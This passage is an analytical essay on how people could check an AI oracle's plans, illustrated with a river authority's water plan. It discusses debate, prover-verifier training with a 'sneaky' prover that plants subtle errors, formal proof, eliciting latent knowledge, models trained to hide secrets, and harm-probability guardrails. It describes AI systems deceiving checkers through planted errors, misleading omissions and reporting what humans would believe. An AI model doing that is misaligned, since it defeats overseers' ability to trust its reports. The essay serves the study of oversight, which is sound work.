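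Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can, on average, avoid losing to any dishonest Alice, using not much more computing power than she does. An honest Alice can win too, provided that she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it, and Alice argues that the majority do. Overturning her conclusion would take faults in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. The first version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability, which affected the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

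A plan with 40 steps that must all work does badly by this standard. If each step has a 1% chance of failing and the failures never coincide, the plan fails 40% of the time, so ρ is 40. Alice can split the plan into halves, then quarters and so on, so that ρ is only 2 for each split, but these factors multiply over the six levels she needs. The protocol would tend to reject such a plan even if every step were sound, because it cannot distinguish the plan from an obfuscated one.

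Plans with some slack do much better. Suppose any 30 of the 40 measures would be enough to end the shortages. Then the plan fails only if at least 11 measures fail. If each has a 1% chance of failing, the plan fails at most 3.6% of the time, however the failures are related, so ρ is about 3.6. A checker who wants plans that can survive this kind of debate should ask for spare measures, at some extra cost. The result is still a theorem about what training would reward, and it assumes that the final human judgement is right.

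### Training a system to write for weaker checkers

Another remedy is to train the system to write arguments that a less capable reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and rewarded a larger model, the prover, for convincing it. For each problem, they gave the prover either a helpful role, which required a correct solution, or a sneaky role, which required a wrong one. In each round, they trained a new verifier on the earlier provers' solutions, including the deceptive ones, and then trained the prover against it.

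For comparison, they trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the original model's. They were correct more often than the original model's but less often than those of the prover trained only for accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The researchers were surprised that solutions written for a small model also became easier for people to judge.

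The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones had only a single small error, such as one sentence of the problem turned into the wrong equation. People found these errors harder to spot, although this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as possibly flawed. Training worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier the same size as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

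This method needs problems with known answers, since the researchers must be able to tell a helpful solution from a sneaky one. School mathematics has plenty of these. A river authority has some, such as how far the reservoirs fell in past droughts, and could use them to train an oracle to explain its water balances clearly. It has no known answers about ten-year plans. The training might carry over from reservoirs to farm policy, as it did from small models to people, but nobody has shown this. Even without any training, the authority could use the sneaky role to test its own engineers. It could ask an AI to plant one subtle error in each of 50 sound explanations, mix these with untouched ones, and measure how many errors the engineers catch.

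### Formal proof

The oracle can write its argument as a formal proof, in a language with exact rules, and a short program can then check every step. Confidence, style and invented statistics don't affect the result, and a wrong proof of a million lines is no more likely to pass than one of ten. A wrong argument can pass only if the checking program has a fault.

In the discussion of *Tools versus agents*, one participant proposed an oracle that would only take some axioms and a statement and return a proof or a disproof. People would then reset it to its original state. It would know nothing about the outside world, so it could not manipulate anyone in it. Another participant replied that this ignorance would also limit its usefulness. The oracle would become useful for engineering once people gave it some physics, and potentially dangerous once they told it about the Earth and the people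 on it.

Some parts of the basin plan do suit formal proof, especially the program that controls the dams. The oracle could prove that the water never rises above the top of the dam as long as inflow stays below 800 cubic metres per second. The authority can be practically certain of that theorem. But if a storm brings 900 cubic metres per second, the water may flow over the dam without contradicting the proof. Whether 800 is a safe limit depends on the weather, and people must still check that the symbols in the theorem describe the real gates.

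Proof cannot establish that farmers will switch crops, because no axioms determine what farmers will do. A proof that assumed they would switch would be valid but useless, and it could even do harm if the authority's board heard that the plan was "formally proved" and did not ask what the proof assumed.

### Dividing up the basin plan

Checking a practical plan requires several of these methods, because its steps depend on different kinds of evidence. Formal proof suits the dam controls. The engineers can test the oracle's water-balance program on past droughts. Debate suits disputes that someone can settle by checking a record, such as a dispute over the effect of an earlier price rise. The authority should choose a critic from a different developer, since two copies of the same model may make the same mistake. If the authority has time for only one change, it should ask for the best arguments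 against each step as well as those in favour.

None of these methods can settle what farmers will do, but the authority can test it by raising prices in two of its 20 districts for a couple of dry seasons and measuring river use, groundwater levels and planted crops. It should choose the districts itself, after the oracle has stated its predictions, so that nobody can fit the plan to the test. If the oracle predicted that a third of the land would change crops and the survey finds that 4% did, the explanation was wrong, even if it was convincing.

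## Looking for effects that a true explanation leaves out

Suppose the trial goes well. Farmers in the two districts switch crops as the oracle predicted, the engineers find no fault in the water balance, and experiments on the oracle confirm that it chose the plan for the reasons it gave. The authority carries out all 40 steps and the shortages end, but in year six the fishery below the lowest dam collapses.

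Everything in the explanation was true. Some of the plan's steps hold back the spring flood so that the reservoirs are full in summer, which is part of the reason the towns have water. But the fish spawned on meadows that the flood used to cover. The authority had asked only why the plan would end the shortages, and the loss of the meadows does not affect the towns' water supply, so the explanation had no need to mention it.

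More detail about why the plan works would not have revealed what happens to the fish. If the plan is equally likely to succeed whether or not the fish survive, their survival is not part of the reason it works, just as a coin toss in another country is not.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of the ways language models deceive, separates omission from fabrication and from true statements that mislead by their framing. It counts missing context as omission even when it serves no goal, which fits the fishery case. Checking for false statements does not catch omissions. In a test conversation from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), a model told a possible donor nothing false about a charity, so a count of its deceptive statements came to zero, but its omissions left the donor with false beliefs about the charity.

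Medicine provides some evidence on how often this happens, since doctors keep lists of treatments' side effects. Seah and Bitterman (2026), in *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, found that models systematically missed rare and long-term effects. The models did much better when they worked from lists compiled by clinicians. *WHBench* (2026) tested 22 models on women's health. They often gave a main recommendation without a follow-up timeline or monitoring plan. The share of answers with an unsafe statement or omission ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were worst at accounting for patients' social circumstances, such as money and insurance. None did so in even a fifth of cases. Newer models may omit less, but a fishery collapse in year six is the sort of late effect on other people that these models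 tended to miss.

### Why reading the plan does not reveal its effects

Yudkowsky has argued that people cannot make up for such omissions by studying the plan themselves. An AI that is better than people in some field searches options that they do not, so they cannot check every possibility it considers or foresee everything its output will do. The output also has its effects only through the real world, which people understand incompletely. An instruction to keep a dam gate closed until 10 May is clear, but it contains nothing about its effect on fish. The authority's staff may know from experience what a new reservoir does to a river, but nobody has experience of these 40 measures together.

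Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who were shown a correct design would not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of nature they did not know. He used the example to argue that an AI could manipulate its operators by a method they could read in advance without understanding, since people know so little about their own minds.

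Demanding reasons partly answers this, because the thirteenth-century readers would get an explanation as well as a design. The oracle could teach them that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates, which they could test with a wet cloth. But understanding why the air comes out cold would not tell them what else the machine does. Around 1930, manufacturers began to cool refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, and their engineers understood well why this worked. Chemists did not discover until the 1970s that these gases damage the ozone layer.

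Yudkowsky's argument is convincing if the checker has only the plan and its justification, but less so if the checker can question the oracle, because a system that predicts the basin well enough to find the plan may also have predicted what happens to the fish. Separately, he holds that any plan whose effects people can fully follow must be a weak one.

### Getting a system to report what it predicts

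Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A solution would get a system to report what it knows about the world, rather than what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake while the video still looks perfect.

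To predict that video, the AI must in some form have worked out that the diamond would be gone. So an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft happened.

It is hard to train the AI to answer honestly. Its developers can add a component called a reporter, which answers questions using the AI's internal state, and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the truth. A "direct translator", a reporter that puts the AI's own prediction into words, gets all of these cases right. So does a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool the person, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the developers label a case wrongly, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because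 it reproduces their mistake.

In the river basin, the authority might judge the fishery by the weight of fish landed at the harbour. After the spawning stops, boats could keep landings steady for some years by catching the remaining older fish. An oracle that predicts both the steady landings and the later collapse has presumably registered that there are no young fish. A direct translator would report this when the authority asks about the stock. A human simulator would report that the fishery is healthy, because a biologist would conclude that from the landings.

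Better training cases rule out some bad reporters but not all. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. If the camera software had 100 weaknesses and the operator exploited one that an observer hadn't thought of, a reporter that imitates this observer would fail. A reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, would pass, but it would still miss any tampering that no person could think of. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters for varied answers, because a human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a good fake. But a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

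*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this problem as a theorem. The theorem covers training that depends only on how a system behaves and does not favour any one system among those that perform equally well. If the people giving feedback would make mistakes in some situation not covered in training, such training may produce a system that imitates their judgement, even if all their feedback during training was correct. If they make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will imitate them.

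The theorem about perfect feedback shows that a dishonest system is possible, but not how likely it is, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the system. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. In theory, though, the Scientist AI's training objective does distinguish between the two kinds of reporter. If a system answered questions about fish with a biologist's opinion, its answers would differ from the posterior and so would not minimize the objective, provided that "the stock is healthy" keeps its ordinary meaning. The dispute therefore depends on that assumption, which Bengio and his co-authors have not yet tested.

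### Bengio's partial answer

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) accepted that the Scientist AI does not solve the problem, but argued that safety requires less than a full solution. Because the training data mark claims and facts differently, a user can ask whether the fish survive rather than whether a biologist would say so. In effect, the system answers "true" if the probability is close to one, "false" if it is close to zero, and "unknown" otherwise. At worst, it answers "unknown" to a question it could have answered. With enough data and computing power, its confident answers would be reliable, so a checker who treats "unknown" as a reason to stop would be safe.

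Even an ideal forecaster would be uncertain whether a fishery will collapse, so Bengio asks about the probability instead. The statement "the probability of a collapse is below 0.01" refers to the posterior, so it is either true or false once the data and the prior are fixed. The authority could then require a confident "true" before it acts. This rule is sensible, but it could stop nearly every ambitious plan if the system often answers "unknown".

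Bengio and his co-authors admit that no such question could uncover beliefs the network cannot put into words. The network might predict harbour landings from a pattern in water temperature and flow that corresponds to nothing in fisheries science. The authority does not need to understand that pattern if it can ask about the collapse itself, but the network may not use the pattern when it answers a question in words. Asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of the unobserved statements drifts during training.

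### The guardrail as a question about harm

An answer of "unknown" protects the authority only if somebody asks the question. The Scientist AI's guardrail makes sure that the system always asks about certain harms. People name a harmful event in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates its probability twice, once assuming that the system releases its answer and once assuming that it withholds it. The same comparison works for carrying out a plan and not carrying it out. The guardrail then converts each probability *p* into log-odds,

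ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and blocks the answer or plan if the log-odds rise by at least a chosen threshold.

Let the named harm be the collapse of the fishery within ten years, with a probability of 0.5% without the plan and 2% with it. The excess is

ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.005 / 0.995) = −3.89 + 5.29 = 1.40.

A threshold of 1 therefore blocks the plan. It allows the odds of the harm to grow by a factor of up to about 2.7, so a plan that raised the risk from 0.5% to 1.2% would pass.

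| Risk without the plan | Risk with the plan | Excess log-odds | Result at a threshold of 1 | Extra cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.10 | Withheld | 2 |
| 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.88 | Released | 7 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 1.40 | Withheld | 15 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 | Released | 200 |

The rule is strict about rare harms and lenient about harms that are already likely. That makes sense for catastrophes, which ought to be rare, but it works badly for a struggling fishery. If the stock already had an even chance of collapsing, a plan that raised the risk to 70% would pass. The authority could also limit how many percentage points a plan may add to the risk.

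The result also depends on which two situations the Predictor compares. If the authority adopts only half of the plans it receives, releasing this one raises the risk to 1.25%, not 2%. The excess falls to 0.92 and the plan passes, although it is no safer to carry out. A checker should therefore ask what the risk would be if people followed every step.

The guardrail covers only the harms that people have named. If the authority named only "a town runs out of water", the guardrail would not check for harm to the fishery. When a search returns the most effective plan that passes the guardrail, nothing steers it away from harms missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition of harm able to withstand such a search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. A broad description such as "serious damage to the river" catches more, and the Predictor can allow for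 several readings of it. But serious damage of some kind may already be quite likely, in which case harm to the fishery adds little to the log-odds. Naming narrow harms makes the test more sensitive but requires a long list.

The data must also contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether they do, and their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes. An honest Predictor trained on everything chemists had written by 1930 would have had little basis for connecting refrigerators with the ozone layer. If nobody has recorded where the basin's fish spawn, the Predictor might put the risk of collapse at 0.6% instead of 2%. The excess would then be 0.18, and the plan would pass easily.

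The guardrail also depends on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is doubtful if towns will run dry without a plan. Another limit is that several acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. If the authority asked for its plan in three parts and each part added 0.9 to the log-odds, all three would pass, but together they would raise the risk from 0.5% to about 7%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

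### Questions to ask besides "why?"

The obvious question to ask the oracle is "what else will change, and for whom?" This can reveal effects that the oracle has predicted but had no reason to mention. Because the models in the radiation study missed rare and late effects, the authority should then ask about the effects on its own list, which should cover at least fish, groundwater, flood safety, farm jobs and control of the dams. It could base the list on what went wrong after earlier water projects elsewhere.

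For each item, the authority can ask how likely it is with the plan and without it. Asking for a number directly seems to work fairly well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated models' beliefs from many of their responses. In the best models, a single requested probability accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance of those estimates, though it did worse in weaker models. This shows that the number fits the model's other behaviour, but it could still be wrong.

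Direct questions can also fail outright. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to expose the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. A checker could begin a report with "The worst damage from this plan was" and let the oracle complete it. The oracle may make up what follows, but the checker can then ask about each item.

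The question "Which of our measurements would still look normal if this went wrong?" is aimed at the situation in the SmartVault. A good answer would be that harbour landings lag behind the loss of young fish. The authority could then start counting young fish in year one. The question "Which steps can we not undo, and from what date?" reveals a different kind of problem. The authority can open a dam gate again next spring, but once the last engineers who can run the dams by hand have retired, training others may take years.

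The authority should also ask, "What would you recommend if the fishery had to survive?" If the best such plan has a 0.60 chance of ending the shortages instead of 0.62, the water supply can be fixed almost as reliably without losing the fish, and the original search didn't take them into account. If the chance drops to 0.30, the authority has to choose between protecting the fishery and having a much better chance of ending the shortages, a choice that the explanation of the original plan left out.

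The authority can find omissions that nobody thought to ask about by having a few people read the explanation and write down what they now expect the basin to look like in ten years. It can then ask the oracle separately how likely each expectation is. If the readers all assume that the spring flood will continue and the oracle gives this a probability of 0.03, the explanation has misled them even though everything it says is true. The oracle still knows only what has been written down, so the authority should also take the plan to the fishing villages, where somebody probably knows which meadows the fish use.

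## Estimating how much power plans lose when they must be explained

If the authority rejects every plan that nobody can explain to it, it will reject some good ones. Yudkowsky thinks this requirement leaves almost nothing worth having. Point 30 of his June 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone is about plans that people check before acting on them. He argues that a plan people could not have made themselves uses something about the world that the AI has worked out and they have not, so they cannot predict all the plan's effects from their own knowledge. If they can predict all of them beforehand, the AI is "much weaker than humans in that domain". He was writing about pivotal acts, and concluded that no plan for one is both strong enough to work and simple enough for people to check.

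Plan power is how much further a plan can move the world towards its goal than people could unaided. If Yudkowsky is right, a plan that people fully understand has no power in this sense.

### Why people might check what they could not find

The argument starts from a gap in people's knowledge, which may be tiny. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a four-digit lock faces 10,000 possibilities but can test a suggested one in seconds. The river authority is partly in this position. Its engineers may understand dams, prices and crops well but not know which of 10^40 possible combinations of measures would end the shortages. The thirteenth-century readers of an air conditioner's design have a bigger gap, because they don't know a law of nature and must learn it before they can check anything.

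But people can learn from an explanation, so their ignorance before they read it does not determine what they can check afterwards. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires that the oracle cannot teach them enough in the time available. One commenter who defended him in 2026 said roughly that people might in principle understand a design for machines that destroy the world's AI chips, but that it could take them months or years.

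Yudkowsky also sets a very high standard when he asks people to work out all of a plan's results. Nobody has worked out all the effects of an ordinary reservoir before building it, so by this standard people cannot check their own plans either. It is more reasonable to ask whether a checker can rule out serious harm. The answer depends on the plan and does not follow from an AI having found it.

He supports his argument by pointing out that nobody could guarantee they understood every effect of a plan written by someone as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them. This comparison with a deceiver has less force against an honest oracle of the kind Bengio wants to build. It still has some, because a search for high-scoring plans can favour the ones whose faults checkers overlook.

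Yudkowsky had allowed an exception in the 2021 conversations. When he and Ngo discussed AIs that prove theorems, he imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of whole numbers. He thought people might plausibly get such a proof from a fairly shallow system that had memorised many patterns and searched very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. So he accepted that people could safely use at least one result slightly beyond their reach, but he denied that helping to solve AI alignment is anything like it.

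### The case that checking is easier

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the SmartVault thought experiment, replied to the whole list later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He wrote that the claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

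When a reader asked for examples, Christiano answered that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Confirming that general relativity explains the observations is much easier than inventing the theory, and testing a graphics chip is much easier than building one. Some of his examples came with conditions. Someone judging a machine learning paper may need other people to repeat the experiments, and someone judging software should be able to run it, see good tests, and get a clear explanation of what the programmer did and why. In the river basin, this means demanding both a checkable explanation and some trials.

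Computer scientists make the claim precise with the class NP. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but anyone given the primes can check them in a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds sudoku puzzles and the code for a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although a user can soon tell whether the site works.

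A checker who can ask questions can verify more. Suppose an AI claims that two balls have different colours, and the checker is colour-blind. He hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the AI whether he did. If the balls looked identical, the AI could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the checker can therefore be almost certain that the balls differ, even though he cannot see the difference. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that, in interactive proofs like this one, a checker with little computing power can use random questions to test any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory. This holds even if settling the claim would take the computer longer than the age of the universe.

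These methods need an exact claim, which "farmers will trust the authority" is not.

### Wentworth's objections

Wentworth thinks the comparison with NP begs the question, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He offered a problem where checking is harder than solving. Anyone can write a one-line computer program that eventually stops, but judging whether somebody else's program stops is much harder, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method works for every program.

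For a single yes-or-no question, checking an answer cannot be harder than working it out, because the checker can always ignore the answer and start from scratch. Wentworth's example instead compares writing programs, where a person can keep to the kinds she understands, with judging other people's programs, where she has to deal with whatever they send.

Christiano replied that he would not have to deal with it. If he asked for a program that stops and could not tell whether the one he received did, he would send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. If he asked for a pile of sand more than six inches high and could not tell whether he had got one, he would ask for a higher pile. The river authority intends to treat its oracle the same way, so it needs to know how many good plans remain after it rejects the obscure ones.

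Wentworth answered that asking again does not help against an opponent who is looking for something that will fool the checker. He thought that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If they faced a death sentence for every error they missed, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either. Wentworth traced much of the difficulty to claims about every possible case, such as "this software has no security holes".

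Christiano agreed that checking arbitrary software for holes is much harder than writing secure software. But people can usually confirm a hole once a critic correctly points it out, so AI systems could search for holes and people could judge what they find, much as in debate. In contests where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, the tricks he had looked at were fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once explained. Wentworth was unconvinced, because even if there were many flaws that people couldn't recognise when explained, people would rarely notice that they had missed them. He took jury trials as a sign that ordinary people often cannot tell when one lawyer has exposed a flaw in the other's case.

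He returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), writing that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in some way he had never noticed. Manufacturers have no reason to fix such flaws because buyers do not notice them. He expects people who delegate research to AI to have the same trouble, since they do not know what to pay attention to. In the comments, he gave the example of a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. When it fails, a worker may be unable to tell whether his own part was to blame. He also pointed out that writing an exact specification for a program can be as much work as writing the program.

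A reader objected that when he learned more about popular products, he mostly discovered clever features he had not known about. Buyers also have little time, so faults they could find only with unlimited research do not show that they chose badly. Wentworth and Christiano are partly applying different standards. A refrigerator with hidden faults still keeps food cold, and people who could never have built one are much better off with it. That supports Christiano if the question is whether people benefit from delegating. But it is weak evidence that people would notice hidden harm, such as the damage refrigerator coolant did to the ozone layer.

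### Superhuman results that people could check

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that people can check results they could not find themselves. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. Most mathematicians believed him for decades. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with many more such pairs. People could check the proof even though they had failed to find these arrangements and had expected them not to exist.

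Andreas Maier describes a similar surprise in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows as a power of *n*. Decades of work had brought the best known power down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true power to be 2. An AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in November 2026 showed that it is exactly 2.25. Outside researchers had by then found their own proofs of the faster method, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a language for formal proofs. In September, OpenAI's model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can "blow up", meaning that the speed they predict becomes infinite. Scientific American reported that Lean had certified this proof too, which all but guarantees that it is correct.

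OpenAI published ten such results at once on 1 August 2026, all on problems that had been open for at least a decade. They filled 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), and each came with a proof that a machine can recheck. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 of computing. Willison (2026), who understood this as the price per problem, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. The number of failures matters for judging how capable the model is, but not for trusting the proofs, because repeated attempts do not make Lean more likely to accept a bad proof, though they can help a bad argument get past a human reader.

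People can trust these proofs before they understand them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen responded to an AI proof in his own field. The proof is about how quickly the chance of winning a game falls when players who share quantum entanglement must win many copies of it at once. It started where one of his papers had stopped. Yuen presumed it was correct because there was reportedly a Lean version, but he expected to need some time to digest it. OpenAI had also released an account of the model's reasoning, which he found "interesting but opaque". The account went from a statement of the problem to an intuitive leap, and then to unusual calculations showing that the leap worked.

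Human readers are less reliable without a program such as Lean. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, and took 11 years to find the mistake. So the new proofs refute the general claim that people cannot check what they could not have found, but partly because a program does the checking. Proofs also have no side effects to overlook. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true has her answer once Lean accepts the proof, but the authority wants to end the shortages without causing any of a long list of other problems.

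In cryptography, the same case can support either side. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack in 60 hours that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key with 128 bits of strength, this reduces an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. The work cost about $100,000, and Willison quotes a prompt in which the researchers told the model they did not want "low hanging fruit". PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it a day after Anthropic published the attack.

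The designers accepted in a day what experts had missed for two years, which is what Christiano would predict. But the experts had spent those two years checking whether HAWK was secure, and had not noticed that it wasn't. They could confirm a flaw once someone showed it to them, but could not confirm that there were none. The claim "This plan will not cause serious harm" also requires confirming an absence, so a checker can quickly recognise a harm that a critic points out and still approve a plan with a harm that no critic has found.

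Biologists can often do without the explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports laboratory tests of new proteins based on designs by a general-purpose model, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. The tests found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). If each design has an independent 11% chance, testing 20 of them gives about a 90% chance of at least one success. The researchers do not need to know why a design should work, because a failure uses up only one test. But the test shows only whether a protein binds its target, and a protein that does may still be useless or harmful as a medicine.

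The best evidence on teaching people to understand superhuman decisions comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that were stronger along the line of play it preferred than along lines it had considered and rejected, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept the concepts that another AI could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

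In one position, most strong players would keep attacking the black king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. That relieved the pressure on the king and gave Black time to prepare, but it was the only plan that kept White's advantage. The published version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), notes that it is hard to name such a concept without oversimplifying it. The researchers therefore taught by example. Four top grandmasters, including world champions, solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

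| Grandmaster | Moves matching AlphaZero's before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The percentages are consistent with 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying and 24 out of 52 afterwards. The researchers taught everyone who took part, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They also selected concepts that were easy to teach. Even so, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the moves after seeing worked examples, and Schut and colleagues describe a case where the teaching failed. People can evidently learn some of a superhuman system's concepts, but the system would lose much of its strength if it could play only the moves they understood.

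### Where explanation would stop working

Ngo used a list of tasks to ask where Wentworth's argument about dangerous plans begins to apply. The list is also useful for asking how far explanation can go. It runs from winning a chess game to taking over the galaxy, and includes founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States and solving the alignment problem.

| Task | How people could check the answer | What they might miss |
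|---|---|---|
| Beat a chess grandmaster | Play the moves | Very little |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Read it | Very little |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Run a formal proof through a checking program | A mistake in the formal statement |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Follow its sales and costs for some years | Harm that does not reduce sales |
| Cure cancer | Test treatments on cells, animals and patients | Rare or late side effects |
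| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Compare it with much smaller companies | What so much economic power does to politics |
| Solve the alignment problem | Test the method on weaker AI systems | Failures that appear only in stronger ones |
| Take over the United States or the galaxy | Study the argument, since nobody can safely run a trial | How everyone else would respond |

A task can be extremely hard even when its solution is easy to check. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is much harder for people than founding a billion-dollar company, but a program can check a formal proof and nobody can check a business plan that way. Explanation becomes unreliable when people cannot try a small version of the plan first, and when success depends on how other people respond. A plan to end the water shortages is roughly as hard to check as a plan to found a company or cure cancer. The authority can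 test most of the measures in a few districts, but it cannot test their combined effect on the whole river ten years later.

Even chess is hard to turn into a plan that someone could read in advance. One commenter on Ngo's list doubted that any written instructions would let a beginner beat a decent player, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies. Another pointed out that a complete plan for a series of experiments would have to specify what to do after every possible result. Similarly, if each year in the basin can be wet, normal or dry, ten years can unfold in 3^10 = 59,049 ways. Nobody could read separate instructions for each, so a plan short enough to read has to contain a rule for deciding what to do, or leave the decisions to somebody or something else.

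### A toy model of the loss

Suppose that an oracle generates a million plans at random, with values that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and knows exactly how good each one is. On average, the best plan will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Now suppose that people can follow an explanation for only 1% of the plans, and that these are neither better nor worse than the rest. The best of these 10,000 plans will be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so requiring an explanation preserves about four-fifths of the advantage.

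The loss is much greater if a few plans are worth vastly more than the others. Suppose the share of plans worth more than *x* is 1/*x*², a heavy tail with exponent 2. One plan in 10,000 is then worth more than 100, and one in a million more than 1,000. The best plan is typically worth about 1,000 without the requirement and about 100 with it, so the requirement reduces its value tenfold. With an exponent of 1, the reduction would be a hundredfold.

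| Share of the million plans that people can explain | Best plan with a bell curve (standard deviations above average) | Typical best plan with a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 320 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 2.5 | 10 |

New companies are probably closer to the heavy-tailed case, because a few of them earn most of the profits. The value of a water plan has a ceiling, since the water authority gains little from more water once the shortages end. So the authority cares mainly about whether any plan it can understand is good enough.

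With the bell curve, about 1,350 of the million plans are at least 3 standard deviations above average. If that is enough to end the shortages, people can explain about 13 of them, and the authority loses almost nothing by requiring explanations. If success takes 4 standard deviations, only about 32 plans work, and the chance that people can explain at least one is 27%. At 4.5 standard deviations, that chance falls to about 3%, although without the requirement the authority would still have a 97% chance of finding a plan that works. A fairly small increase in the task's difficulty can therefore make success unlikely when plans must be explained.

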